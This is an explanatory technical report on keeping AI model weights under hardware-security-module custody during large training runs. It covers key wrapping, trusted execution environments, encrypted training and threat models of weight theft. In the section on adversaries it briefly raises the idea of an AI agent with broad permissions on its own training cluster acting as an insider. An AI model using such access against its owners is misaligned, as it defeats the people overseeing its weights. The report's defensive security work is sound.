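# Keeping AI model weights under hardware security module custody during distributed training

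## What custody of weights means and where a hardware security module fits

Hardware security module custody protects an AI model's weights by protecting the keys that decrypt them. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and performs operations with them without releasing them unencrypted. Custody means control over who and what can obtain usable weights. The owner gets that control by encrypting the stored copies and deciding which people and machines may use the keys.

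The method comes from settings where the secret is small and rarely changes, such as the signing key of a certificate authority. In a large training run, by contrast, thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) rewrite terabytes of weights every few seconds, and each GPU needs its share in readable form to compute with it. An HSM can hold the keys throughout, but it is less obvious how much control over the weights this gives, and which other hardware has to take over where it gives none.

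Owners worry about the weights in particular because a thief who has them can run the model with only ordinary inference hardware and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights themselves. RAND (2024), drawing on interviews with more than 30 security and AI experts, points out that the weights hold the results of everything spent on computing, data and algorithmic work during training. It put the cost of running a stolen model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Only the weights' size favours the defender, since terabytes are hard to copy out of a building unnoticed.

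### One training step, and what it sends where

A training step starts with a batch of text. The model predicts each next token, the software measures the error, and a backward pass through the network computes the gradient, which is, for each weight, the rate at which the error would change if that weight changed slightly. An optimiser then turns gradients into updates. The usual choice, Adam, keeps two running averages, or moments, for every weight. For a weight *w* with gradient *g*, it computes

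*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*

*v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

*w* ← *w* − η*m* / (√*v* + ε)

where η is the step size, β₁ and β₂ are constants a little below 1, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. (The full algorithm also corrects *m* and *v* for having started at zero.) Anyone who wants to resume an interrupted run therefore needs *m* and *v* as well as the weights. Together they make up the training state, and a saved copy of it is a checkpoint. Hardware in clusters of thousands of GPUs fails often, so the software saves checkpoints at regular intervals. A thief who only wants to use the model can ignore the moments, and the part worth stealing is then much smaller than the part the owner has to store.

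As an invented but realistically sized example, a training run might involve a dense model with 1 trillion parameters, where "dense" means that every parameter is used to process every token. GPUs do most of the arithmetic with 16-bit weights because it is faster. The optimiser also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, because many individual updates are so small that 16-bit rounding would erase them.

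| Part of the training state | Bytes per parameter | Size at 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit master copy | 4 | 4 TB |
| Two Adam moments, 32 bits each | 8 | 8 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

The table omits gradients because the cluster recomputes them at each step and then discards them. The run uses 8,192 GPUs, with eight in each of 1,024 servers. Each step processes 10 million tokens and takes about 12 seconds. A step requires 6 × 10¹⁹ operations by the common rule of six operations per parameter per token, or about 610 trillion operations a second for each GPU. The software saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, or about every 150 steps.

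No single GPU can hold 14 TB, so the software splits the work across several, and each way of splitting it sends different data between them.

Tensor parallelism slices the matrices inside each layer and gives each GPU one slice. Each GPU then computes only a partial result, so the group runs an all-reduce several times per layer, in which each GPU contributes a tensor (an array of numbers) and all of them receive the sum. These tensors are activations, the intermediate values that the network computes from its input, and their gradients on the backward pass. Because these exchanges are so frequent, engineers usually keep a tensor-parallel group on NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs in one server or rack. The illustrative run splits each layer eight ways, one slice for each GPU in a server.

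Pipeline parallelism divides the model by depth into 16 stages, each a block of consecutive layers held on its own server. Only the activations at the boundary between two stages travel forward and their gradients travel back, so the traffic is comparatively light.

Under data parallelism, the cluster holds many copies of the model, 64 in this run, and each copy processes a different part of the batch. At the end of the step, the copies sum their gradients so that all make the same update. To save memory, many teams also divide the optimiser's statistics among the copies. Each GPU then updates only its own portion of the weights and sends the new values to the others, so the weights themselves cross the network at every step. Gradients are sensitive too, because an eavesdropper with one old checkpoint, the optimiser's settings and every later summed gradient could replay the updates and get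 very close to the current weights.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Different GPUs host different experts. At each mixture-of-experts layer, the GPUs send each token's activations to the GPUs hosting its chosen experts, then collect the results. The pattern of this all-to-all exchange changes with the text. The illustrative run trains a dense model, so it doesn't use expert parallelism, but many of the largest models do.

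One copy of the model occupies 128 GPUs in 16 servers, so the 8,192 GPUs hold 64 copies. Each GPU holds about 15.6 GB of 16-bit weights and each server 125 GB. A person who reads the memory of one server gets a sixteenth of the model, which is probably useless alone, but each of the 64 sets of 16 servers contains the whole model.

### The cipher, the module and its certificate

Bulk encryption in this field mostly uses AES-GCM. AES is a standard cipher that scrambles 16 bytes at a time under a secret key, and GCM is a method for applying it to longer data. The sender picks a nonce, a number that must never be used twice with the same key, and uses AES to encrypt a counter that starts from it. This produces a stream of random-looking bytes, which the sender combines with the data bit by bit using exclusive-or. The sender also computes a short tag from the result, usually 16 bytes long, which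 nobody can produce without the key. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the data if the two tags differ. Cryptographers call this authenticated encryption because an attacker can't read a checkpoint or change it unnoticed. The tag can also cover a label that stays readable, such as the checkpoint's step number.

GCM suits large files because hardware can process the blocks in parallel, but it requires a different nonce for each encryption under the same key. If two pieces of data share a key and nonce, they also share a keystream, and an eavesdropper can XOR the two ciphertexts to cancel it out and get the XOR of the originals. Reusing a nonce also helps an attacker forge tags. When thousands of GPUs in a cluster write under one key, there are many chances for a nonce to be repeated.

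Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026) describes one such HSM, a PCI Express card in a tamper-resistant enclosure, built around one embedded processor. It encrypts, signs and manages keys for other software, and Entrust also sells it inside a network appliance that many servers can share. It supports AES-GCM with keys of up to 256 bits and does not allow the import or export of secret or private keys in plaintext. The card is good at small operations on keys but far too slow for the traffic of a GPU cluster, so in the usual design it never handles the bulk data. It holds a root key and uses it to wrap (encrypt) the data keys with which servers encrypt the checkpoints, so the module processes only 32 bytes while the servers process 14 TB.

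Buyers judge such devices largely by a certificate under FIPS 140-3, the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules. *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019) sets out four increasing levels of security across areas that include physical security, authentication, key management and self-tests. Accredited independent laboratories test each module, and a joint US-Canadian government programme reviews the results and issues the validation, according to *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, from the US standards institute NIST. Level 3 adds authentication of individual users rather than roles, and physical mechanisms that detect and respond to tampering, according to *FIPS 140-3*, a summary by the certification consultancy Corsec. Level 2 requires only that tampering leave visible evidence.

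A Level 3 certificate is worth having because, for federal agencies, NIST regards data protected by unvalidated cryptography as unprotected plaintext, according to its *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. The certificate covers only the module inside its defined boundary, in a stated configuration and with stated firmware. The validation does not test whether the surrounding system asks the module to decrypt the right data for the right people. It is intended for modules that protect sensitive but unclassified information, which is a modest standard for a model that intelligence services may want.

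FIPS 140-3 certification may also leave out side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers a key from a module's power use, emissions or timing. Saarinen, a cryptographer at PQShield, wrote that the standard mandates tests of defences against these attacks, and he expected a specific test method at Levels 3 and 4. Yet the nShield 5s has an overall Level 3 rating, and Entrust marks "non-invasive security", the heading for these attacks, as not applicable. A buyer who cares about side channels has to read the module's security policy as well as the level on its certificate.

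Under the schedule in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, all remaining certificates for the older FIPS 140-2 standard moved to a historical list in September 2026. NIST still supports using those modules in existing systems, but a new custody design should use modules validated under FIPS 140-3.

### Where the module's control ends

Weights exist in four states during a run, and the HSM's grip is different in each.

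Weights stored in checkpoint files on disk are the easy case. Each file is encrypted with a data key, which is itself encrypted under the root key. No one can unwrap the data key without the HSM, so the HSM directly controls access to the files. If the owner disables the root key and no plaintext data keys exist elsewhere, every stored copy becomes unreadable at once.

When weights move over a link between GPUs, servers or storage, the two ends of the link agree on a temporary key and do the encryption themselves, in a network card, a processor or the GPU. An HSM can certify the identities of the two ends before they connect, but it does not handle the traffic, so it has no direct control over the weights in transit.

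Weights also sit in processor memory for most of the run, and in the GPU's registers and arithmetic units during computation. The HSM is not involved in either state. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can protect the weights there. It is a hardware-isolated area of a CPU or GPU, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter its contents. Some TEEs encrypt their memory, while others rely on blocking access to it. In both cases, the weights are unencrypted in the arithmetic units, where isolation is their only protection.

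Attestation links the HSM and the TEE. It is a signed hardware report of what device and software are running, which a remote party checks before trusting the machine. Running a workload inside attested TEEs is called confidential computing. With attestation, the owner can set a rule that the system releases a data key only to machines that run approved code on genuine hardware. The HSM can therefore control whether weights enter a machine in readable form, but the TEE has to control what happens to them afterwards. Once the system has released a data key, the owner cannot recall it and can only refuse later requests.

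### Five adversaries

How much any of this helps depends on who is trying to get the weights.

An outside intruder comes in over the network, through a software flaw or a stolen password. If the intruder copies checkpoint files from storage, HSM custody fully protects the weights, because the 14 TB of copied data is unreadable without the key. A better attack is to take over a machine or account that already has permission to decrypt, since an HSM prevents theft of the key but not its misuse.

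An insider with administrator rights can log in to a server that holds decrypted weights, or change the training code so that it writes an extra, unencrypted copy. The useful defences are rules that require several people to approve a change and attestation that detects altered code. The HSM enforces these checks by withholding keys. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that companies should treat AI models themselves as a new kind of insider. A model that works as a software agent with broad permissions on its own training cluster would fall into this category.

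The cloud operator owns the building, the host software and the firmware beneath the customer's programs. Ordinary disk encryption does little against an operator who can read the running machine's memory. Chip makers designed TEEs to protect against such an operator. If the operator also administers the HSM, the customer's control of the keys depends on the operator's honesty and procedures.

Someone with physical access, such as a technician or a burglar, can pull out drives, attach a probe to a memory bus or put a device between two components. The HSM's enclosure protects the keys inside it, but the GPU server that holds the decrypted weights has no such enclosure.

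A state can do all of this at once, and can also exploit unknown software flaws, tamper with the supply chain, and bribe or extort staff. RAND counted 38 distinct ways to attack weights, in nine categories, and found evidence that attackers had used the vast majority of them against real systems. RAND stresses that strength against one category does not make up for weakness in another, so even an excellent HSM does not protect against an engineer who takes a bribe.

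### RAND's security levels and the official advice on HSMs

RAND also produced the scale that people in the field now use to rate such defences. Its 2024 report defines five security levels by the attackers a system should withstand. For each level it lists security measures, including all those from the levels below. A few of these measures directly concern weights and keys.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Selected measures for weights and keys |
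|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Encryption of at least 128 bits, on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or opportunistic efforts | 256-bit encryption in storage, all keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people for full copies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state cyber units | Confidential computing, hardware limits on data leaving the site |
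| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND offers the levels for rough calibration, not as a compliance standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought nothing would stop a determined state. SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, guessed that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, but she noted that no company states its level publicly.

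Confidential computing was one of two points on which RAND found overwhelming agreement, although RAND judged the GPU version not yet ready for production in mid-2024. Under RAND's conditions, the trusted execution environment (TEE) must resist physical attack, which GPU implementations at that time did not. The key that encrypts the weights must originate in the TEE and stay there. The TEE must also run only audited, signed code that decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the model's response.

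These conditions describe a finished model answering questions, and they fit training badly. Training code must constantly send new weights to other GPUs and to storage, so the rule can require at most that weights leave the TEE only in encrypted form. If the key existed in only one TEE and that server failed, a different machine could not load the checkpoint. Something outside the TEEs therefore has to hold the key for replacement machines, which is the natural role for an HSM in a training cluster.

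Another SL4 measure shows how different the two situations are. RAND suggests that all connections from the protected site to the outside should together carry no more than perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year. For the illustrative model, that is 100 GB a year, or about 3 kilobytes a second, so one full checkpoint would use up 140 years of the allowance. A training run can meet this limit only if the protected site is the whole data centre, including checkpoint storage, which RAND's definition permits.

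The plainest official advice on HSMs is in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the NSA wrote with two other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It tells organisations to encrypt model weights at rest and keep the encryption keys in an HSM for decryption on demand. For archived models, it explains that the keys should be stored separately so that an attacker does not find them with the encrypted model. It also recommends requiring two people to access weights.

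One line of the guidance goes further and lists "using an HSM" among the ways to store the weights themselves. RAND makes a related recommendation for SL5, to develop HSM-like devices with an interface made for machine learning. Both proposals would put the weights, and not just their keys, inside the module. NSA and its partners were writing mainly for organisations that run models someone else has built. Those models' weights stay fixed between releases, whereas the illustrative run produces a new set every 12 seconds.

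## Why the weights cannot stay inside the module or stay encrypted while they are trained

Taken literally, HSM custody would mean the module holds the weights. It could store them, decrypt and re-encrypt them whenever the GPUs need them, or run the training itself. Manufacturers publish enough figures to test each option against the illustrative run. The other way to keep readable weights off the GPUs is to keep the weights encrypted during training, which cryptographers can already do for very small networks.

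### What a module can store

Thales' July 2026 product brief, *Luna Network HSM 7*, describes a common kind of HSM, an appliance one rack unit high that servers reach over Ethernet. The top model has up to 64 MB of memory and the cheapest has 4 MB. Either is plenty for 32-byte keys, but holding the 2 TB of 16-bit weights would take more than 31,000 of the top model, and holding the full 14 TB of training state would take about 219,000.

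Modules are much better suited to operations on keys. Thales rates its top model at 10,000 RSA operations or 22,000 elliptic-curve operations a second. Servers use these two main families of public-key cryptography to prove their identity and agree on keys. AWS reports about 2,000 RSA signatures a second from two modules in its CloudHSM service, so the pair could produce one signature for each of the run's 1,024 servers in about half a second.

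Azure Cloud HSM, a module that customers rent in Microsoft's cloud, can unwrap 10,000 AES keys a second, according to Microsoft's *Service limits*. One instance could therefore unwrap a separate data key for each of the 8,192 GPUs in under a second, processing only 262 kilobytes. But the service creates only one new key a second and stores at most 3,200, which is too few for one per GPU. The owner therefore has to keep most data keys outside the module in wrapped form.

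### Passing the weights through a module

If the weights instead stayed encrypted in ordinary storage, the module would have to decrypt them for the GPUs at the start of each step. At 1 GB/s, decrypting 2 TB would take 2,000 seconds, while the whole step takes 12. The owner would need 167 modules working in parallel to decrypt them in that time.

Real modules are often far slower. Entrust gives the clearest figure: its largest nShield Connect appliance encrypts 9.7 MB/s with a 256-bit AES key when the data arrives in 1,024-byte pieces. Microsoft allows 10,000 AES operations a second on 4 KB pieces, or about 41 MB/s, and up to three times that when all three parts of an instance are available.

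Other makers state only operations per second, so the speed in bytes depends on how much data each operation covers. Throughput can be much higher with larger pieces because every request has a fixed overhead. When IBM (2020) tested the encryption unit inside the processor of its z15 mainframe, throughput rose from 275 MB/s on 1 KB pieces to 12.6 GB/s on 1 MB pieces. The table below assumes 4 KB pieces, as Microsoft does, for Thales and for Marvell, a chip maker that sells HSM cards. Thales rates its top model at 17,000 AES-GCM operations per second. Tom's Hardware's *Marvell Unveils LiquidSecurity 2 HSM* reported up to 1 million for Marvell's card.

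| Module or service | Speed | Time to pass 2 TB once | Units needed to do it in 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrust nShield Connect XC High | 9.7 MB/s | 57 hours | 17,200 |
| Azure Cloud HSM, one part available | 41 MB/s | 13.6 hours | 4,070 |
| Thales Luna, top model (assuming 4 KB pieces) | 70 MB/s | 8 hours | 2,390 |
| Azure Cloud HSM, all three parts | 123 MB/s | 4.5 hours | 1,360 |
| Marvell LiquidSecurity 2 (assuming 4 KB pieces) | 4.1 GB/s | 8 minutes | 41 |

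These counts assume that speed rises in proportion to the number of modules. AWS measured a smaller gain for signatures, from 2,000 a second with two modules to 5,000 with six, but the single client machine sending the requests may have limited the result.

The network connection also limits how fast the weights can move. The top Luna has two 10-gigabit ports, which together need at least 800 seconds to carry 2 TB, even if encryption takes no time. Marvell's *LiquidSecurity 2 Cloud HSM Adapter* is a card that plugs into a server over an eight-lane PCIe 4.0 link. The link carries about 16 GB/s in each direction, so transferring the weights would still take about two minutes.

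The Marvell figure may be too high. Microsoft runs Azure Cloud HSM on modules from Marvell's LiquidSecurity range but promises customers only a hundredth of the advertised rate. Perhaps Marvell measured small messages, or Microsoft divides each card among many customers. Still, if the assumption of 4 KB pieces holds, 41 cards would be a small purchase for a cluster with 1,024 servers.

The real requirement would be higher because the modules would also have to encrypt the updated weights at the end of each step, which doubles the number of cards to 82. If the modules decrypted the weights separately for each of the run's 64 copies of the model, decryption alone would take about 2,600 cards, which a well-funded company could also buy.

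An attacker on the GPU server would have the same access to the weights even if the module were infinitely fast. Once the module has decrypted the weights, it sends them to a GPU, which holds them in readable form for the rest of the step. Encrypting the connection between module and GPU doesn't help, because the GPU then needs a key to decrypt what it receives.

### Running the training in a module

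The module would have to do the training arithmetic itself to keep readable weights inside. Some HSMs can run customers' programs. Entrust's CodeSafe option runs an application inside the protected enclosure, and Marvell offers something similar. Thales' *FM Architecture* describes the version for Luna modules, in which a customer's program becomes part of the firmware. All such programs on a module share 8 MB for code, 4 MB of tamper-protected storage and about 100 MB of working memory, and they run on a single thread.

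At 14 bytes per parameter, 100 MB holds the training state of a model with about 7 million parameters, while the illustrative model has 140,000 times as many.

The gap in computing power is even wider. Even if a program in the module could do 10 billion operations a second, which is a generous assumption, a single training step of about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations would take 190 years. Finishing each step in 12 seconds would require 500 million modules. HSM makers have had little reason to close this gap, because their customers buy the devices to sign data and unwrap keys. Entrust's *Hardware Security Modules* lists up to 11,680 RSA signatures a second for its newer appliances, against 8,600 for the nShield Connect, an increase that is useful to a certificate authority but irrelevant to training.

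RAND's proposal for an HSM-like device with a machine-learning interface would require a new kind of machine, in practice a GPU server in an enclosure that detects tampering. A Luna appliance draws at most 100 watts, whereas a single training GPU can draw about ten times as much, so the designers would have to remove a lot of heat from a sealed box. They would also have to connect more than a thousand of these boxes to train the model. The device might be worth building, because it would protect against someone with a probe better than an ordinary server can, but the GPUs inside would still compute on unencrypted weights.

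### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Given encryptions of *a* and *b*, the computer can produce an encryption of *a* + *b* or *ab*, and only the holder of the decryption key can read the answer. A fully homomorphic scheme allows any number of these operations in a row.

This would be an ideal form of custody. In principle, the owner could keep the decryption key in an HSM and send encrypted weights to a cluster it didn't trust at all. The cluster would return the trained weights, still encrypted. But encryption would only keep the weights secret. A dishonest operator could run the wrong program or damage the encrypted weights, and the owner would need another check to detect this.

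The difficulty comes from noise, a small random error that each ciphertext contains for security. Adding two ciphertexts increases the noise slightly, while multiplying them increases it much more, and if it grows too large, decryption gives the wrong answer. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) recounts that Gentry solved this in 2009 with a technique called bootstrapping. The computer runs the decryption procedure homomorphically on a noisy ciphertext, using an encrypted copy of the decryption key. This produces a new encryption of the same number with less noise, so the computer can continue, but bootstrapping takes a lot of computation.

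Work on neural networks often uses CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic named after its inventors, Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. One CKKS ciphertext contains thousands of numbers in separate slots. The computer can add or multiply two ciphertexts slot by slot, and it can rotate a ciphertext, which shifts every number along by some number of slots. All other operations have to be built from these. To multiply an *n* × *n* matrix *W* by a vector *x*, for example, the software can store the diagonals of the matrix, *d*₀ to *d*ₙ₋₁, each wrapping around at the edge, and compute

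*Wx* = Σᵢ *d*ᵢ ⊙ rot(*x*, *i*)

where rot(*x*, *i*) is *x* shifted by *i* slots and ⊙ means multiplication slot by slot. Done directly, this takes about *n* rotations. A standard trick called baby-step giant-step groups the shifts and reduces the number to about 2√*n*, or from 1,024 to 64 for a matrix with 1,024 rows.

Inference, which means running a finished model on an input, is easier to do under encryption than training. The freshly encrypted data passes through the network once, so the number of multiplications in a row depends only on the network's depth. In training, each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the chain of multiplications gets longer at every step, and the computer has to keep bootstrapping the weights until the run ends.

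Many private inference systems also hide only the user's question. The server holds the weights unencrypted, and multiplying a ciphertext by a known number takes less computation than multiplying two ciphertexts. Custody requires the weights to be secret too, so the server has to multiply ciphertexts together. The backward pass also multiplies by the transpose of each weight matrix, and rearranging packed numbers into a transpose takes further rotations.

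CKKS also has no direct way to compare two numbers, divide them or take a square root. Software approximates these and other non-linear functions with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication but are accurate only within a limited range. Even inference needs these approximations for the network's activation functions. Training with Adam also requires a square root and a division for every weight at every step. A more accurate polynomial usually needs more multiplications, which means more frequent bootstrapping.

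Finally, *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* identifies memory as a major bottleneck in most encrypted networks, because the ciphertexts are large and the keys for rotation and bootstrapping are very large.

### The best encrypted training so far

*ReBoot* (2025) presents a way to train multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of multi-layer network, entirely on encrypted data and without help from the key holder during training. According to the paper, earlier research had mostly trained simpler models, or only the last layer of a network.

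A year later, Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, moved most of this kind of training onto a GPU. The training data was MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. 100 updates to the network took 14,268 seconds (nearly four hours) on a CPU and 293 seconds on the GPU, a speedup of about 49 times. Both versions produced exactly the same weights. With setup and the final test included, the speedup was 41 times.

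In a longer GPU run, Mihara made ten passes over 4,800 images in 2,967 seconds. The network then classified 90.35% of the test images correctly, against 90.41% for an identical network trained without encryption. Encryption therefore made almost no difference to accuracy in this run, but Mihara tested only one random starting point. Mihara also checked that the CPU and GPU results matched exactly for only 100 updates, whereas the longer run had 1,000. Mihara reports that the released version of ReBoot falls short of a common security threshold, which makes it a poor baseline for speed.

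By a rough estimate, the longer encrypted run on a GPU was about 10,000 times slower than plain training on a laptop would be. Networks for this task often have around 100,000 parameters. At six operations per parameter per image, the run amounts to about 3 × 10¹⁰ useful operations, which a laptop doing 100 billion operations a second would finish in about 0.3 seconds.

The comparison with a training cluster is worse, because a plain GPU is much faster than a laptop. On the same assumption, Mihara's GPU completed about 10 million useful operations a second. If the illustrative run's 8,192 GPUs each worked at that rate and divided the work perfectly, one step would take about 24 years. If Mihara's network was ten times larger than assumed, the step would take a little over two years. Both estimates are crude because they ignore the memory and communication that a large encrypted model would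 need.

Researchers would need to make encrypted training about 60 million times faster to bring 24 years down to 12 seconds. Moving it to a GPU made it 49 times faster, and it may well keep improving quickly, but a factor of 60 million is between four and five more improvements of that size multiplied together.

### Splitting the weights between separate parties

Secure multi-party computation instead splits each secret number into shares and gives them to different parties, who compute on the shares together without any of them seeing the number. *SecureRouter* (2026) describes a common version for two parties, in which all arithmetic is modulo some large number *L*. To share *x*, the owner picks a random number as the first share and chooses the second so that the two add up to *x* modulo *L*, so each share is random on its own.

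Addition is easy, because each party adds the shares it already has. Multiplication requires the parties to communicate. The usual method needs a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*. The parties hold shares of all three, but neither knows the numbers. To multiply *x* by *y*, they exchange enough information to reveal ε = *x* − *a* and δ = *y* − *b*. This is safe because *a* and *b* are random and hide *x* and *y* completely. Since *x* = ε + *a* and *y* = δ + *b*,

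*xy* = *c* + ε*b* + δ*a* + εδ

and each party can compute its share of the right-hand side on its own. For example, let *L* be 100, *x* = 7 and *y* = 5, with a triple of *a* = 20, *b* = 31 and *c* = 20 (620 modulo 100). The parties reveal ε = 87 and δ = 74. The sum is 20 + 2,697 + 1,480 + 6,438 = 10,635, which is 35 modulo 100, as it should be.

The guarantee holds only if the parties don't pool their shares. If one company ran both halves of the cluster, an administrator with access to both could add the shares and recover the weights, so the company would need an independent partner with its own cluster. The simplest protocols also assume that each party follows the instructions, and protecting against a party that cheats adds overhead.

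Training requires much more communication than inference. At inference, the weights never change, so the parties can mask each weight matrix once, exchange the result and reuse it for every query. During training, they need fresh masks at every step, because if they reused a mask, subtracting the old masked weights from the new ones would reveal the update. For 1 trillion weights in 64-bit arithmetic, which is commonly used, each party would send the other 8 TB per step. To finish in 12 seconds, their link would have to carry 667 GB/s in each direction, not counting the masked activations for 10 million tokens.

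Non-linear functions require additional messages. Choosing between two values without revealing the choice takes oblivious transfer, a protocol in which one party obtains one of several items from the other. The sender doesn't learn which item, and the receiver learns nothing about the rest. When an exchange depends on the previous answer, the GPUs have to wait for a message to cross the network. Because these delays matter so much, *HawkEye* (2025) offers a tool to work out how much communication a model needs without running it.

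Recent progress on large models has been in inference. *FuseFSS* (2026) reviews several systems that run transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on secret shares. One of them, Sigma, combines GPUs with function secret sharing, which splits a function between two parties so that each can evaluate its part with less communication. According to *FuseFSS*, these systems show that secure inference can be practical, but good performance usually depends on designing and checking a separate protocol for each operation in the network. Training this way would also require protocols for the backward pass and the optimiser's square roots and divisions.

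### Keys in the module, weights in the processor

So a processor must hold the weights of a model this size unencrypted while training them. The HSM can still control the keys, and HSM makers have increasingly designed their products for this arrangement.

IBM's mainframes, an established example, contain an HSM card whose master keys, according to IBM, are never visible outside it. When a program wants to encrypt a large amount of data, the card decrypts the data key and re-encrypts it under a key that belongs to the processor's own encryption unit. The operating system handles only the encrypted data key. The encryption unit then encrypts the data at up to 12.6 GB/s, and the system reuses the re-encrypted key for later requests without going back to the card. IBM measured considerably lower speeds when the card encrypted the data itself, and recommends that approach only where security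 requires it.

Cloud providers are moving the module closer to the data for similar reasons. Microsoft architect Kelly (2025) described central groups of HSMs as hard to scale and impractical for some workloads in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*. Microsoft therefore designed a small HSM chip to put in each new server. *Azure integrated hardware security module overview* describes the chip as a local cache for keys that can also encrypt and decrypt data. The chip loses its keys when the virtual machine restarts, so a central service still has to keep the permanent copies.

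The chip is not yet much use for training. It supports only Windows, while large training clusters generally run Linux. It also doesn't currently work with Azure's confidential virtual machines, which run inside a TEE, although Kelly's design includes TDISP, a standard for connecting devices to a TEE. Using the two together matters because the chip protects only the keys, and a TEE is the practical substitute for the module's enclosure in protecting the readable weights.

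## How one root key protects a whole cluster

An HSM with a few megabytes of memory can control access to thousands of terabytes of checkpoints because keys can encrypt other keys. Envelope encryption means encrypting data keys with a higher-level key. Designers can add more layers in the same way, but AWS points out that the top key must remain in plaintext, or nobody could decrypt anything. Here, the top key is the root key in the HSM.

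### From the root key to a checkpoint

Three layers of keys are enough for the illustrative run:

1. Before training starts, the HSM generates a root key and a run key. It wraps the run key under the root key, and the owner stores the wrapped copy in an ordinary database.
2. To save a checkpoint, each server generates a random 32-byte data key and encrypts its own share of the training state with it, about 13.7 GB.
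3. The server sends the data key over an encrypted connection to the HSM, which wraps it under the run key and sends it back. The server stores the wrapped key next to the encrypted file and erases the plaintext key.
4. To load the checkpoint later, a server sends the wrapped data key to the HSM. If the server has permission, the HSM unwraps the key and returns it, and the server decrypts the file.

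If the run lasts 90 days and the owner keeps every checkpoint, there would be 4,320 checkpoints totaling about 60,000 TB, encrypted under 4.4 million data keys. The module would handle 33 KB of keys per checkpoint and about 142 MB over the whole run.

Google Cloud protects its customers' stored data in much the same way. It splits the data into chunks of up to several gigabytes, gives each chunk its own data key and uses a new key whenever a chunk changes. The storage system generates the data keys, and a central service called Keystore wraps them. Most of Google's storage systems also keep some wrapping keys themselves, which reduces delays but leaves more keys outside the central service. The illustrative run makes 1,024 requests every 30 minutes, an average of less than one a second, so it doesn't need local wrapping keys and the run key can stay in the HSM.

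### How much one key should unlock

The owner could use fewer data keys or more of them. This table compares four choices over the same 90 days.

| One data key for | Data keys | HSM requests per checkpoint saved | What one leaked key unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run | 1 | None after start-up | All 4,320 checkpoints |
| Each checkpoint | 4,320 | About 1,024, as every server needs the key | One complete checkpoint |
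| Each server's share of a checkpoint | 4.4 million | 1,024 | 13.7 GB |
| Each GPU's share of a checkpoint | 35 million | 8,192 | 1.7 GB |

The last column also shows the smallest amount of data the owner can cut off by withdrawing one key.

Any late checkpoint contains nearly the finished model, so if each checkpoint has its own key and a late one leaks, the owner is hardly better off than if the key for the whole run had leaked. Dividing each checkpoint among many keys gives better protection, because a thief then needs about a thousand keys to assemble the model. Using a separate key for each GPU adds little more, because an intruder who controls a server can already read a sixteenth of the weights from its memory.

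*Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft of NIST's guidance, suggests using a data key for no more than a single file or disk sector. In practice, the amount of data each key encrypts varies by product. Google Cloud uses several keys for each virtual disk but sometimes only one for a whole database table.

The run key unwraps every data key, so narrow data keys don't help if it leaks. For this reason, Barker and Barker also advise limiting how many keys one wrapping key protects, although they don't give a number.

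An AWS encryption library builds the middle layer another way, using a one-way function to compute a new wrapping key for every data key from a "branch key" and 16 random bytes. Since each wrapping key is practically unique, thousands of servers can work independently with little risk of repeating a nonce under the same key. But anyone who gets the branch key and the stored random bytes can recompute all the wrapping keys, so the branch key needs as much protection as the run key.

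### When every server asks at once

The HSM is busiest when the whole cluster starts and every server needs its key before it can load a checkpoint. The time needed to supply all the keys depends on the number of requests and how fast the HSM or key service can answer them.

| Case | Requests | At 1,000 a second | At 10,000 a second | At 100,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key per server | 1,024 | 1.0 s | 0.1 s | 0.01 s |
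| One key per GPU | 8,192 | 8.2 s | 0.8 s | 0.08 s |
| Three keys per GPU | 24,576 | 25 s | 2.5 s | 0.25 s |

The third case could arise if the owner resumed the run on a different number of GPUs. The old shares would no longer match the new layout, and a GPU might need parts of several old shares.

The first and last rates are default limits for AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). AWS (2024) raised the limit to 100,000 operations a second for symmetric keys, which both encrypt and decrypt, in three of its regions. The limit for RSA and elliptic-curve keys is 1,000 a second in every region. The middle rate is a round figure between the other two.

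AWS throttles requests above the limit, so the start-up software must be able to wait and retry. Customers can ask AWS to raise most of these limits, but not the ones for keys in their own CloudHSM modules. According to AWS's *Request quotas*, operations on these keys count towards both an account limit and a limit for the group of modules. An owner who wants dedicated modules therefore needs to check their capacity before the run.

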